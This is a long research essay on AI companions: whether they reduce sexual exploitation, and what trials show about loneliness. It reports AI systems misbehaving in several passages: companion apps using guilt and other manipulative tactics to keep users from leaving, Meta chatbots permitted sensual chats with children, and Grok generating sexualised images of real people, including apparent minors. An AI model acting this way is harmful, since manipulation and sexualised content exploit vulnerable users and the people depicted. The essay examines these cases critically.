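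Arguments from long-term trends are no better. Richardson notes that the share of men who reported ever having paid for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000, and links the growth of the sex industry to the internet. But much else changed in that decade, and the share might have risen faster without artificial substitutes. The Adam Smith Institute's *The Coming Moral Panic About Sex Robots*, which predicts that robots will replace some paid sex, points out that if artificial substitutes have no visible connection with prostitution, Richardson can't use them to show that robots would increase it.

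Advocates mention businesses in Japan and South Korea that rent out sex dolls, partly to avoid laws against prostitution. Some customers will pay for a doll, but nobody seems to have counted how many would otherwise have paid a person. At the expensive end of the market, people with easy access to AI, including newly rich AI workers, still pay for human company. TechFlow's *AI 越厉害，真人女友越贵* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Forbes cover story, reports that top escorts in San Francisco now charge at least $3,000 an hour, when $1,000 was rare five years earlier. Those prices reflect the habits of a few wealthy people, so we can infer little from them about the rest of the trade.

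Even solid evidence that some buyers cut back would not be enough to show that AI companions reduce sexual exploitation. Suppose 1,000 people each buy sex ten times a year, and a companion app becomes popular.

| Group | People | Purchases each before | Purchases each after | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who cut back | 100 | 10 | 5 | −500 |
| Buyers who carry on | 900 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
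| New buyers | 50 | 0 | 10 | +500 |
| Net effect | | | | 0 |

A researcher who interviewed only existing buyers would find 500 fewer purchases and call the app a success. The 50 new buyers might be people who gained confidence from sexual chats, or who wanted physical contact that a chatbot can't provide. Since far more people use companions than buy sex, a small share of users could cancel the gain by starting to buy sex. If the app had 10,000 users who had never paid for sex, the gain would disappear once one in 200 of them did.

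A randomised trial could measure both groups, but it would have to be large. If 2% of participants would normally pay for sex in a year, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%, and about 73,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 1.8%.

Researchers could run a cheaper test using changes the companies have made. Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 and partly restored it after users protested. If sexual chats replace paid sex or pornography, affected users' spending on these should have risen in the weeks without the chats, relative to that of users of other apps. Payment records could show whether it did. Researchers could also check whether spending on sites such as OnlyFans, where subscribers pay performers directly, rises when companion apps raise their prices. Such a rise would be a positive cross-price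 effect, the usual sign of a substitute.

### Would a smaller market mean fewer victims?

Suppose there are no new buyers, so purchases fall from 10,000 to 9,500. Suppose also that traffickers control the sellers in 2,000 of the original 10,000 purchases. The effect on victims depends on which purchases disappear.

| Purchases that disappear | Coerced purchases left | Share of remaining purchases |
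|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 20% |
| 500, spread evenly | 1,900 | 20% |
| 500, all from willing sellers | 2,000 | 21% |
| 500, all from coerced sellers | 1,500 | 16% |

The same 5% fall could leave the number of coerced purchases unchanged or cut it by a quarter, depending on which customers switch. Critics and advocates disagree about who would. The Adam Smith Institute predicts that robots will appeal most to buyers who don't care about mutuality, and suggests that these are the more harmful ones. Richardson's account of control implies that the most harmful buyers will be the last to give up real people. Neither side has data on who would switch, although this matters more to victims than the size of the fall.

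Falling demand also lowers prices and earnings, so willing sellers may leave for other work. A trafficker who takes most of a victim's earnings can keep operating at lower prices, so the coerced share of the market could rise. But lower profits also give traffickers less reason to recruit new victims, which is the effect Mars hopes for. A legal sex trade raises the same uncertainty in reverse, because nobody knows how the size of the market affects the share of people in it who are trafficked.

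Critics have feared that robots and dolls would make trafficking worse, and opponents of a proposed doll brothel in Houston cited trafficking as a reason to ban it. Hancock, who once worked with Richardson's campaign and now criticises it, replies in *Should society accept sex robots?* (2020) that there is no empirical evidence of more trafficking where such brothels open. But there are few doll brothels and trafficking is hard to count, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the brothels are harmless.

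Sellers who lose customers could also be harmed. Danaher notes that poverty drives many people into sex work, and those who lose income may accept customers they would have refused before. If AI girlfriends take over webcam work first, some performers may start meeting customers in person, where the risk of violence is higher. The Economist wrote in a January 2026 post, reproduced by nss magazine, that online sex work has become more difficult and that "up-close interactions may matter more than ever". If that leads performers to work in person, companions will have displaced harm onto the people they were supposed to protect.

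### Sexual chat with minors

AI companions might reduce sexual exploitation elsewhere, but they can also be a means of it, most clearly when the user is a child. Most American teenagers have tried an AI companion. A chatbot built for role-play tends to continue whatever scene its user begins, and it may also introduce sex unprompted. Some of the Character.AI users whom Kieserman and Andreou studied complained of too much sexual content, while others complained of too little. An adult who exchanged the same sexual messages with a 13-year-old could face prosecution for grooming.

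A chatbot has no sexual interest in a child, so responsibility lies with the company that designs and sells it. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. Character.AI, which several families had sued, stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended chats in November 2025. Age limits work only if a company can tell how old its users are.

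Nobody has shown that teenagers who use AI companions have less contact with adult strangers online, so the substitution argument lacks evidence here too. A defender could still argue that a teenager who is curious about sex is safer with a chatbot than with such a stranger, but some teenagers might become more vulnerable if a chatbot taught them to regard sexual attention from a dominant older character as normal.

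### Keeping lonely users talking and paying

Companies that make AI companions earn money from subscriptions, advertising or long conversations, so they gain when a user finds it hard to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 replies that popular companion apps gave when users said goodbye. More than a third used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments with American adults, replies like these led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. People kept talking out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

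Those experiments measured minutes of extra chat, not lasting dependence or money spent. The risk is greater when the user is attached to the companion. *Me and My Bot* describes how many Replika users felt real loss when the company removed erotic role-play. A company that can take away a partner overnight has a lot of power over its customers, even if it never intends to use it. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections*, people who used companion apps or AI pornography reported more loneliness and were at higher risk of depression. This suggests that many people exposed to these tactics would find them hard to resist, though it doesn't show that the apps made them lonely.

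Whether a companion app's manipulation counts as sexual exploitation depends on how the app makes money. A chatty AI friend that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye is manipulative. An app that flirts with a lonely person and then charges for the next intimate message comes much closer to sexual exploitation, because the company is taking advantage of a vulnerable person's sexual feelings for profit.

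### Image tools that undress real people

People can use image generators to exploit others who have never used an AI product. A user uploads an ordinary photograph, and the software replaces the clothed parts with a realistic but invented naked body. The person in the photograph did not agree to the new picture, and their friends, employers or classmates may believe it is genuine.

Such tools used to be specialist apps, but general-purpose chatbots made them available to far more people. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample, and not every image altered a photograph of a real person. An EU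 ban on "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated child abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The case for AI girlfriends as a humane alternative to webcam work assumes that no real person is involved. Undressing tools make naked pictures of real people, and they are unlikely to replace anything worse. Before they existed, someone who wanted a naked picture of a colleague usually had to do without. A few users might otherwise have filmed her secretly or pressured her for pictures, but most would probably never have done either, so their use of these tools adds new harm.

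## Did earlier forms of artificial company relieve loneliness?

The claim that AI companions relieve loneliness has a longer history than the claim that they prevent exploitation. Since the 1990s, researchers have asked whether television, the internet, robot animals and voice assistants give people company or isolate them. Several seem to ease loneliness for a while, but the evidence of longer relief comes mostly from technologies that connect people with each other.

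### Television, novels and comfort food

American adults spend 56% of their leisure time watching television and films and 13% socialising, according to figures in Gabriel, Valenti and Young (2016), *Social Surrogates, Social Motivations, and Everyday Activities*. The psychologists argue that much of this solitary time meets a social need. Their social surrogacy hypothesis is that a favourite programme gives viewers a sense of belonging and reduces the effects of rejection.

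*Social surrogacy* (Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg, 2009) reports four studies on whether favourite television programmes ease loneliness and rejection, which University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009) summarises. In the first, 701 students said they turned to favourite programmes when lonely and felt less lonely while watching them, but not while watching whatever happened to be on. In the second, 102 students wrote at greater length about a favourite programme if something had just stirred their need to belong. In the third, with 116 participants, recalling a fight with someone close lowered people's mood and self-esteem, unless they then wrote about a favourite programme.

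In the fourth study, 222 people wrote about a favourite programme, filler television or an academic success, then completed word fragments such as "exc___", which could become "exclude" or "excite". Those who had written about a favourite programme produced fewer words about rejection.

Nobody watched television in these experiments, and the researchers measured feelings within minutes. At most, the results show that thinking about a favourite programme can make someone feel a little better in a bad moment.

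A related experiment on comfort food has not held up well. In it, people who generally trust those close to them felt less lonely after recalling a fight if they then wrote about a comfort food instead of a new food. *Is comfort food really good for the soul?* (Ong, IJzerman and Leung, 2015) repeated the experiment with more than 600 people in three countries. The table gives average loneliness scores for trusting people who had recalled a fight.

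| Sample | Wrote about comfort food | Wrote about new food |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 1.47 | 1.94 |
| United States | 1.81 | 2.14 |
| Singapore | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| Netherlands | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Only the American sample showed a difference in the same direction as the original, and it was not statistically significant. In Singapore and the Netherlands, recalling a fight in an essay had not made these people lonelier, so comfort food had no added loneliness to relieve. The television research used the same kind of essay to make people feel rejected, so it may have the same problem.

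Evidence from daily life is more about what people do than how they feel afterwards. Murray, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Real-World Rejections Motivate People to Seek Out Symbolic Social Bonds?*, analysed diaries that 2,794 people in Britain and the United States kept early in the COVID-19 pandemic. People spent more time with favourite shows, books and celebrities when they had spent more time than usual around friends, partners or relatives who hurt them. A second sample of 691 people gave a similar result. These people had company, though it was painful, and the researchers did not measure whether the shows helped.

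In 2005, the psychologists Gardner, Pickett and Knowles described a related habit they called social snacking, in which people who miss others look at photographs or reread letters. This symbolic contact eases the need for a while, but it could either help people wait for real company or make them less inclined to seek it. Derrick and her co-authors likewise left open whether television satisfies the need to belong or only suppresses it.

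*Social snacking with a virtual agent* (Krämer, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) found tentative evidence that artificial company may reduce the desire for social contact. In the study, 79 people interacted with an animated character that either responded to them with its body language or did not. Responsiveness made no overall difference to how connected people felt. But among those with a strong need to belong, people who met the responsive character were less willing to take part in social activities afterwards. The effect appeared only in this subgroup, and the study recorded people's stated willingness, not whether they later saw fewer friends.

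Gabriel's laboratory has since moved away from the word "surrogate", which implies a poor copy. In the University at Buffalo's *From watching reruns to relationships, there are many ways of feeling connected* (2020), the researcher Paravati says that as long as people feel their need to belong is met, "it doesn't really matter how you're doing it". But loneliness also prompts people to see others, so how they relieve it may matter.

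### The internet

In *Internet paradox* (1998), Robert Kraut and colleagues supplied 73 Pittsburgh households with computers and internet access and followed 169 people in them through their first one to two years online. The more people used the internet, the less they talked with their families, the more their social circles shrank, and the lonelier and more depressed they became. The New York Times reported the findings under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace".

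Every household had internet access, so the study compared heavy users with light ones. It doesn't show that getting the internet made families lonely, though readers often take it that way. A teenager who fell out with friends that year might have become lonelier and also spent more time online.

The study gave rise to the displacement hypothesis, which holds that the internet takes time away from being with other people or replaces close ties with weaker ones. The rival augmentation (or stimulation) hypothesis holds that people use the internet to keep up existing friendships and make new ones.

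*Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2001) followed up with 208 people from the original project. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) describes how the results had changed.

| Outcome | Heavier use, first 12 to 18 months | Heavier use, over two to three years |
|---|---|---|
| Talking with family | Less | No overall effect |
| Social circle | Smaller | No overall effect |
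| Loneliness | Higher | Higher at first, then no effect |
| Depressive symptoms | Higher | Higher at first, then lower |
| Stress | Higher | Higher |

The researchers thought the internet itself had probably changed. In 1995 few of these families' friends were online, and by 1998 the number of Americans with home access had more than quadrupled. The families had also become more experienced with the internet, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations with their data.

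The team then tried to run a randomised experiment with people who had recently bought a computer, offering half of the households free internet service and giving the others $225. Within six months, 94% of the first group and 84% of the second were online. With so small a gap, the experiment would have shown only about a tenth of any effect of access. The researchers gave up on it and again compared heavier with lighter users, adding a group of people who had bought televisions. Trials of chatbots could have the same problem, because people in the comparison group can use one on their phones.

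In this second sample, people who used the internet more gained larger social circles and spent more time face to face with friends and family. As households came online, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television. So the internet seems to have displaced television, an older form of artificial company, more than time with people. *Association of the Extent of Internet Use by Patients With Cancer*, a study of patients in rehabilitation, cites similar evidence that social media took time from other media.

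The benefits were uneven. Kraut and colleagues had set out two possibilities. Under social compensation, shy or isolated people gain most, because they can find online what they lack nearby. Under the "rich get richer" pattern, outgoing people with plenty of support gain most, because they have friends to write to and the skills to make more. The results favoured the second. For loneliness, a simplified version of their model is:

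change in loneliness = b × use + c × (use × extraversion)

The study estimated the interaction between internet use and extraversion at −0.08 and reported no overall effect of internet use on loneliness, so the effect on a person of average extraversion was probably close to zero. A person one standard deviation more outgoing than average who used the internet one standard deviation more would end up roughly 0.08 standard deviations less lonely. With the same increase in use, a person one standard deviation more introverted than average would end up about 0.08 standard deviations lonelier. Both effects are small, and they cancel out in the average.

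People who started with more social support gained more only in talking with their family and learning to use a computer. Their loneliness changed no differently from other people's, so the phrase "rich get richer" overstates the evidence about social support.

A project with poorer families suggests why existing friendships mattered. *Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* describes 117 mostly low-income adults who received free computers and internet access for 16 months. They spent about 43 minutes a day online, but their internet use had no detectable effect on their depression, happiness or number of close friends. They sent only about three emails a week, probably because few people they knew were online. A chatbot doesn't need anyone else to be online, so AI companions may not favour people who already have friends the way the early internet did.

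Nowland, Necka and Cacioppo (2018) argue in their review, *Loneliness and Social Internet Use*, that the internet reduces loneliness when people use it to connect with others and increases it when they use it to escape from them. Adults who spent more time online tended to be lonelier, but those with more Facebook friends tended to be less lonely. People who used Facebook to make friends became less lonely over time, while those who used it to make up for poor social skills became lonelier.

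They add that loneliness also affects how people use the internet. Lonely people expect rejection and tend to withdraw, so they are more likely to let time online replace time with others. If so, the people most attracted to an artificial companion may also be the most likely to use it in a way that keeps them lonely. But most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether the internet use or the loneliness came first.

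### Robot pets

Robot animals are a closer parallel to AI companions because they don't connect their owners to other people. The best known is PARO, a Japanese robot baby seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke or talk to it. Care homes use it mainly with residents who have dementia.

Hayley Robinson and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 40 residents of a care home in Auckland, published in 2013. Half spent two hours a week with PARO for 12 weeks, while the others attended the home's usual activities. Loneliness fell in the PARO group compared with the other group. Residents also touched and talked to the robot more than they did the home's dog.

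Residents met PARO in groups and talked to one another about it, so some of the relief may have come from the conversation. That would still be a benefit, but it would not show that a robot can keep someone company when they are alone in a flat.

In an earlier American trial, published in 2008, Marian Banks and colleagues assigned 38 care home residents to visits from a living dog, visits from Sony's robot dog AIBO, or no visits. Loneliness fell in both visited groups, with no significant difference between the dog and the robot. But with about a dozen people in each group, the trial could have missed a considerable difference. The visits also involved a person, whose company may have helped as much as either dog.

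A plush toy is a stricter comparison because it shows what the robotics add, much as a nicotine-free vape shows what nicotine adds in trials of e-cigarettes. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) randomised 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to the robotic seal PARO, the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working robot more than the switched-off one, but the three groups did not differ on a standard questionnaire about agitation. The trial did not measure loneliness, which people with advanced dementia may be unable to describe, so it does not show whether a responsive robot relieves loneliness better than a soft toy.

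### Voice assistants

Smart speakers can hold simple exchanges and also place calls, so it is hard to separate the effect of the device's company from that of contact with other people. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study by Valerie Jones at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. Her team gave Amazon Echo devices to 34 people over 50 who lived alone and asked them to use the devices for at least 30 minutes a day. Participants greeted the assistant, played games and listened to jokes and meditations. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, and it fell more among those whose device had a screen for video calls.

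One participant, a man in his sixties with mild cognitive impairment, used the screen to call his niece. Jones recalls that he had not seen her for a long time and that his face lit up. Calls like this may explain why the video devices did better, though one anecdote isn't enough to tell how much of the benefit came from relatives. Everyone in the study had a device, and the researchers helped them learn to use it, so some of the fall in loneliness might have occurred without the assistant.

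Nowland and colleagues describe programmes that taught older people to go online. Participants' loneliness remained lower for up to three years, long after the trainers had left. Video calls with family also reduced loneliness. The trainers' company is therefore unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

### What reviews conclude

Reviews of technology and loneliness disagree, partly because they cover different people. Nowland and colleagues find the most encouraging results among older adults and inconsistent ones among younger adults. De Freitas writes that past meta-analyses found no conclusive evidence that technologies other than AI companions reliably reduce loneliness.

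One reason may be that many lonely people don't lack contact. In a British study Bennett describes, only 9% of about 4,500 people who were lonely or socially isolated were both. A device that makes it easier to call relatives can help someone who rarely sees anyone, but it is less useful to someone who feels lonely among family and colleagues. Nowland and colleagues suggest that loneliness is more closely tied to isolation in old age, which would explain why older people gain more.

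De Freitas expects AI companions to do better than earlier technologies because they can make people feel heard. A television character can't reply to a viewer, and PARO can't ask a resident about her day. Older results may therefore underestimate how much a chatbot can relieve loneliness. They may also underestimate the risk of displacing human contact, since the responsive character in Krämer and colleagues' experiment left people with a strong need to belong less willing to socialise.

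## Do people feel less lonely when they are given an AI companion?

Researchers have tested whether chatbots relieve loneliness by choosing at random who talks to one. People usually report feeling less lonely when asked within minutes of a chat. After two weeks or more, most trials find no improvement, and the largest found that people had become lonelier.

### Relief after a single chat

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness. The idea for the research came from interviews with Replika's chief executive and investors, who believed that the app made its users less lonely. Harvard Business School partly funded the work, and the researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

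In April 2023, the researchers recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned each to 15 minutes of one activity. Some chatted with an AI, some with another participant, and some with an AI that the researchers passed off as a person. Others watched YouTube or sat alone and did nothing. Before and after, participants rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale, using three items such as "I feel left out".

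| Activity for 15 minutes | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chat with an AI passed off as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chat with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The AI reduced loneliness about as much as another participant did, but the groups were small. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the true effects could differ by six or seven points in either direction, which is as large as the whole drop in loneliness. The AI reduced loneliness by 3.7 points more than YouTube did, but that difference could also be due to chance. The 11.7-point gap between the AI and doing nothing is much clearer, though about two-fifths of it arose because 15 minutes alone made people lonelier.

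The researchers dropped 305 of the 601 participants for failing a question about the survey, but got similar results with them included. The result for the AI passed off as a person is harder to interpret. Participants who waited more than a minute for a human partner were put in that group, so assignment was not fully random. The researchers then analysed only the 37% who believed the deception, and people who enjoy a chat may be more likely to think they are talking to a human.

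In April 2024 the team tested a week of daily use. One group chatted for 15 minutes a day with a newer AI, GPT-4, and the software kept a summary of each user's messages for later chats. Another group only answered the loneliness questions. In the chatbot group, 314 people completed all seven days, compared with 362 in the other group. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each chat, from 36.6 to 30.7. That is about 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect.

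The long-run benefit depends on how much of that relief remains the next day. Suppose that a share c of it lasts overnight:

gain before tomorrow's chat = c × (gain before today's chat + relief from today's chat)

Over the week, the chatbot group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before its chats, while the other group's averaged about 36 by a rough calculation. If half the relief had lasted, the chatbot group would have averaged about four points lower than the other group. The margin of error is about four points, so a little of the relief may have lasted, but probably not half. In his later review, De Freitas describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief" that does not accumulate across sessions.

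### Feeling heard

De Freitas and his co-authors think chatbots relieve loneliness mainly by making people feel heard. People feel heard when they perceive that someone has understood their thoughts and feelings and received them with attention, empathy and respect. Psychologists had previously studied this almost entirely in interactions between people.

In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,381 people each spent 15 minutes with one of three chatbots. All three ran on GPT-4 with different instructions. The companion, called Jessie, was caring and friendly. The assistant would help with any topic but used formal language and avoided anything personal. The limited chatbot handled grammar, unit conversion and simple arithmetic, and declined every other request.

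| Chatbot | Change in loneliness | Feeling heard (0–100) | Perceived performance (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | −8.7 | 71 | 82 |
| Assistant | −2.1 | 25 | 69 |
| Limited chatbot | +0.5 | 12 | 51 |

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Loneliness fell 6.6 points more with the companion than with the assistant, and feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 of those points. People's views of how well the chatbot kept track of the conversation and responded accounted for much less.

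This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers controlled which chatbot people used, but not whether they felt heard. Participants rated both the chatbot and their own loneliness after the chat, so someone whose mood had improved for another reason might have given the chatbot credit for listening well. The companion also differed from the other chatbots in having a human name and in showing "Jessie is writing" instead of a message about processing the request.

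The relief might also come from distraction or from putting one's feelings into words. The version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026) reports a further experiment in which neither alone explained the effect. De Freitas adds that the companion did better than journaling.

### Trials that lasted weeks

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia directly tested whether an AI can replace a new acquaintance. They assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted an AI called Sam that the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale at the start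 and on day 15.

Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Sam did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing. UBC's account doesn't give the size of these differences. With about 100 students in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the trial doesn't rule out a small benefit from the AI.

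The chatbot's messages contained more empathy than the human partners' messages did, which does not fit well with the theory that feeling heard is what relieves loneliness. Li suggests that people also need to give support, and that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". The students did express less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, but the researchers did not vary how much support students gave, so Li's explanation remains a hypothesis.

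Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested Replika, a commercial AI companion. They assigned 183 people either to chat with it or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale or on a questionnaire about social health. A trial of this size would probably miss a difference smaller than 0.45 standard deviations.

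Replika did temporarily increase how much people wanted company. On days 7 and 14, its users averaged about 1.9 on a five-point scale of wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now", compared with about 1.5 for the word-game players, but the difference had gone by day 21. If a chatbot satisfied the need for company, the score should have fallen, as willingness to socialise did among some people in Krämer and colleagues' experiment with an animated character. The rise could mean that chatting gave people an appetite for company or reminded them of what they lacked.

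Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, whose paper *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* is also the source of the British figures on AI use, tested whether a warmer AI does more good. They made five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, by adding a pattern of numbers called a steering vector to its internal activity at different strengths. The versions ranged from a cold, formal one to one that joked, described emotions and sought friendship. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the trial talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

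The researchers combined an eight-item UCLA loneliness scale with questions about friends and family into one score for social health. At the end of the study, people assigned to warm versions of the AI differed from those assigned to cold ones by 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so warmth made very little difference to social health, if any. It raised people's mood just after a chat by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this benefit shrank over the month.

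People became more attached to the warm versions even as they found them less engaging. They felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI company in future, each by about six points out of 100. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm AI instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. People also keep using nicotine and methadone, but those relieve craving or withdrawal, whereas four weeks with a warm AI did not measurably reduce loneliness.

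Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, compared ways of using ChatGPT. They asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral ChatGPT voice or a more expressive one, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Four of the paper's 11 authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On an eight-item loneliness scale, participants who used voice ended slightly less lonely than those who used text, and those given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. Each difference was about a twentieth of a standard deviation or less.

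Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole sample, but everyone in the trial used an AI. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

In by far the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of a sample of French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Fortune (2026) reports that the sample numbered 12,365 and that people in the AI group found the conversations pleasant. But they became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the comparison group.

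Their objective isolation increased too. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), describes this outcome in terms of real-life interactions. With about 6,000 people in each group, the trial could detect an effect as small as a twentieth of a standard deviation, so a statistically clear rise in loneliness could still be small. Zhao and colleagues asked regular users to give up AI for two weeks and found that their loneliness fell.

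The chats may have displaced time with other people, or daily personal conversations may have made participants dwell on their problems. Two other trials give the second explanation some support. Fang's participants were slightly lonelier after personal topics, and in Kirk's trial people assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a group that spent as long reflecting on the same personal questions without an AI. The journal in Li's trial comes closest, but writing one sentence takes far less time and thought than a conversation.

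A six-week trial that De Freitas cites had a more favourable result. Students given a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely than students given nothing, and felt more connected to their university. Some of the benefit may have come from the students' expectations or the attention they got by taking part. An app designed to strengthen students' ties to their university may also have different effects from one designed to keep them talking to it.

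### Assigned use and heavy use

Several of these papers also report that people who used the AI more, or felt closer to it, fared differently from the rest. Researchers did not assign people to use the AI heavily or feel close to it, so these differences are only correlations, though they can look like experimental results.

The best-known example comes from Fang's trial, in which participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from one minute to almost 28. Those who spent more time were lonelier after four weeks, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But, as in the Pittsburgh study of internet use, an event during the trial could have made some people lonelier and also led them to use the chatbot more, and adjusting for the starting scores wouldn't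 account for that.

In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and his co-authors, by contrast, people who sent more messages had a larger drop in loneliness during the chat. This is no better as evidence of cause, since people who are enjoying a conversation tend to continue it. The two results are compatible if long chats comfort people at the time and lonelier people have more of them.

Letting people choose how long they chat can also distort comparisons between randomly assigned groups. Fang's participants spent 4.4 minutes a day on text chats and 6.2 minutes with the expressive voice, so voice seems to have lengthened the conversations. Fang and colleagues estimated the benefit of voice while holding length of use constant. If longer use makes people lonelier, this estimate leaves out one of the harms of voice. The small advantage of voice is therefore not purely the effect of being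 assigned to it.

Guingrich and Graziano similarly found that Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported that it had done more good to their relationships with family and friends. By day 21 the correlation was 0.71, which is strong for a survey. But seeing Replika as humanlike was not significantly linked to scores on the separate questionnaire about social health. The correlation may arise because people who like a chatbot give favourable answers to every question about it.

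### Why do the results differ?

The trials asked different questions about loneliness and compared the AI with different things.

| Trial | What people rated | AI compared with | Loneliness with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single chat | Loneliness at that moment | Doing nothing | Lower |
| UBC | Loneliness in general, after two weeks | One-sentence journal | No different |
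| Guingrich and Graziano | Loneliness in general, over three weeks | Word games | No different |
| Kirk and colleagues | Loneliness and social ties, after four weeks | A colder AI | No clear difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Loneliness after four weeks | Usual life | Higher |

Timing explains much of the disagreement. A pleasant 15 minutes can change how people say they feel now, but their answers about how often they feel left out should change only if their days do. In Li's trial, chats improved mood, but two weeks of them did not reduce loneliness. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask them right after the interaction. That relief is valuable in itself to someone having a bad evening, but it isn't evidence that the person will be less lonely next month.

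The results also depend on what the companion is compared with. Doing nothing for 15 minutes made people lonelier, and a chatbot that declines most requests is probably irritating, so almost any pleasant activity would seem helpful by comparison. Word games are a harder test because they also occupy and entertain people. But the choice of comparison doesn't explain why loneliness rose in the French trial, where the other group lived as usual.

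The studies also used different kinds of human partner. In the single-chat experiment, the partner was an anonymous online worker whom the participant would probably never meet again. Li's students texted someone starting at the same university, and *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the pairs had met briefly face to face before they began. A third of them exchanged contact details at the end. The students may have become less lonely because they had met a potential friend, which is a real advantage of human contact but not one that an online stranger offers. De Freitas makes the same point about the earlier meeting, and suggests that a human peer may also offer a way into a wider social network.

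De Freitas also wonders whether Li's chatbot retained anything from one day to the next, since a companion that doesn't might help less. Kirk's trial is the best evidence on this, because the researchers randomly chose which participants had an AI with access to earlier chats. Participants noticed the difference, rating the AI's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without, but access did not affect their social health. The chatbot in the week-long experiment also had memory, and its benefits did not build up.

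Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, since they rated their loneliness before and after talking to a caring chatbot. In the week-long experiment, a separate group only imagined chatting with the AI each day and predicted that their loneliness would fall by 4.4 points. The people who did chat reported a fall of 5.9 points, so expectation alone could account for up to three-quarters of the effect.

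To reduce this problem, De Freitas and his colleagues asked 713 people about loneliness only after the chat. Loneliness scores averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had used the limited chatbot. This makes it less likely that the relief came from participants comparing their answers before and after the chat. Expectations may still have influenced the results, because people know that a friendly chatbot is supposed to cheer them up. Comparing answers is less of a problem in the longer trials, because few people remember exactly what they answered weeks before. Li's team had expected the AI to help about as much as a fellow student, so their hopes are unlikely to explain why it did not.

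### Older people and those who are most isolated

Most participants in these trials were not very lonely, so they had little room to improve. Li's students rarely felt isolated at the start, and Fang's participants averaged 2.2 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. In the experiments by De Freitas and his co-authors, people who had been lonelier beforehand did feel relief, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of Li's study, thinks AI companions could still help more isolated people, such as elderly adults, who have fewer chances than students to meet anyone.

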